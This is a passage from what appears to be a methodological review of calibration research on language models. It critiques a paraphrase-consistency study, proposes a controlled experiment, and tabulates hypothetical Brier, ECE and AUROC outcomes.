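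The study is also limited because it measured flips on one dataset and calibration on another, and it reports neither Brier scores nor AUROC. The model that filtered the paraphrases was unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning according to human ratings, or 83% when it accepted only pairs with at least 95% confidence. Some of the inconsistency that training removed may therefore have been a correct response to a change in meaning.

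### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would vary only consistency and measure calibration on a fixed set of answers. A researcher could collect a model's answers to several thousand questions, then train copies of the model to give each answer the same confidence under many wordings, with a different weight on the consistency loss for each copy. The loss should not use the correct answers, because training on them could improve calibration on its own. A control copy would train for equally long to match its own original confidence under each wording separately. All the copies would then rate the original answers under wordings not used in training.

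The Brier identity makes the result easy to interpret. Suppose the untrained model is the one in the four-type example, with a Brier score of 0.21. Training could make it perfectly consistent in at least three ways.

| Confidence for types 1 to 4 after training | Variance across wordings | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.80 |
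| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, training has only removed the variance. In the second, it has also improved the average, which would support a real link between consistency and calibration. The third row shows collapse, which would score better than the first on ECE alone. Estimating the variance requires no labels, so the researcher could do it on as many questions as the budget allows and save the labelled ones for the Brier score of the average.

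To guard against false conclusions, the experiment should start from both overconfident and well-calibrated models, since theory and the guard-model results suggest opposite effects on ECE. Before the final comparison, it should also rescale every copy's confidence, including the untrained model's, using a separate set of labelled answers. If the advantage of consistency training disappears after rescaling, the training only changed the overall level of confidence.

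Whether calibration appears to improve, worsen or stay the same can also depend on how confidence is measured. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured confidence in several ways in the same conversations, before and after an attempt to persuade the model. ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for verbalized confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for the likelihood of the answer, and stayed near 0.2 for P(True). The fall for verbalized confidence was misleading, because stated confidence remained about 0.3 below accuracy throughout.

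*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists other choices that researchers should vary or fix in advance, including how to combine token probabilities, what counts as a correct answer and which estimator of calibration error to use. It also has models rate supplied answers, including the reference answer, a plausible wrong answer and an answer of the wrong type. Adding plausible wrong answers to the fixed set would show whether the trained model still assigns less confidence to Almaty than to Astana.
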